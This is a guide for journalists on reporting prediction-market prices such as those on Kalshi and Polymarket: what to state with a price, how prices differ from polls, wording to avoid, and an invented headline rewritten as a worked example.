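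### What to report with a price

A report that quotes a market price should give seven facts:

1. the exact question the contract settles, including whether it covers the first round, the nomination or the general election
2. the platform
3. the date and time
4. the best bid and the best offer
5. the amount traded, in total and over the past week
6. any financial tie between the platform and the news organisation
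7. the available polls, with their dates, sponsors and undecided voters, or a statement that the reporter found none

A market price and a poll can seem to conflict when they address different questions. Vincent criticises the markets because Polymarket had the Democrat Eric Swalwell at 64% in California's race for governor when polls had Republicans ahead. If that contract was on who would become governor, both could have been right. The polls measured support in a crowded top-two primary, and a Republican could lead the primary and still be unlikely to win in November. In late June, Kalshi's price implied a 9.5% chance that the Republican Steve Hilton would win the governorship.

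The bid, the offer and the recent volume show how far a price can be trusted. Vincent warns that local contracts often have only a few hundred dollars of trading and that the last trade may be old. Total volume alone can mislead, because a market may have been busy in the spring and had almost no trading since. It is sensible to leave out the price of a contract like the one on the Kansas amendment, which had only $205 of trading.

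A reporter should not write that a candidate "has 70%", "leads with 70%" or "has 70% support" when the figure is a price. Reporters should also not call a movement of a cent or two a "surge", particularly if it is smaller than the gap between the bid and the offer. "Will win" is wrong at any price below a dollar. Reporters should reserve "called" for organisations that analyse votes. Kalshi claims to have "called" New York's 2025 mayoral election eight minutes after polls closed, but it had only a very high price.

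Suppose an editor receives this invented headline:

> Moreno surges to 70% support ahead of Senate primary

The 70% is a price of 70 cents, so the headline should read:

> Traders put Moreno's chance of winning Senate primary at about 70%

The first paragraph can supply the rest:

> At 9 a.m. on Monday, the best bid on Kalshi for a contract that pays if Moreno wins the Democratic nomination was 66 cents, and the best offer was 74. Traders have staked $18,000 on the contract, $900 of it in the past week. The price is an estimate of her chance of winning, not of her share of the vote. The latest public poll, which a local university conducted in May, had her at 31%, with 38% undecided. Kalshi sponsors this site's election coverage.

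Only $900 was traded in a week, so the editor could reasonably take the price out of the headline and lead with the undecided voters.
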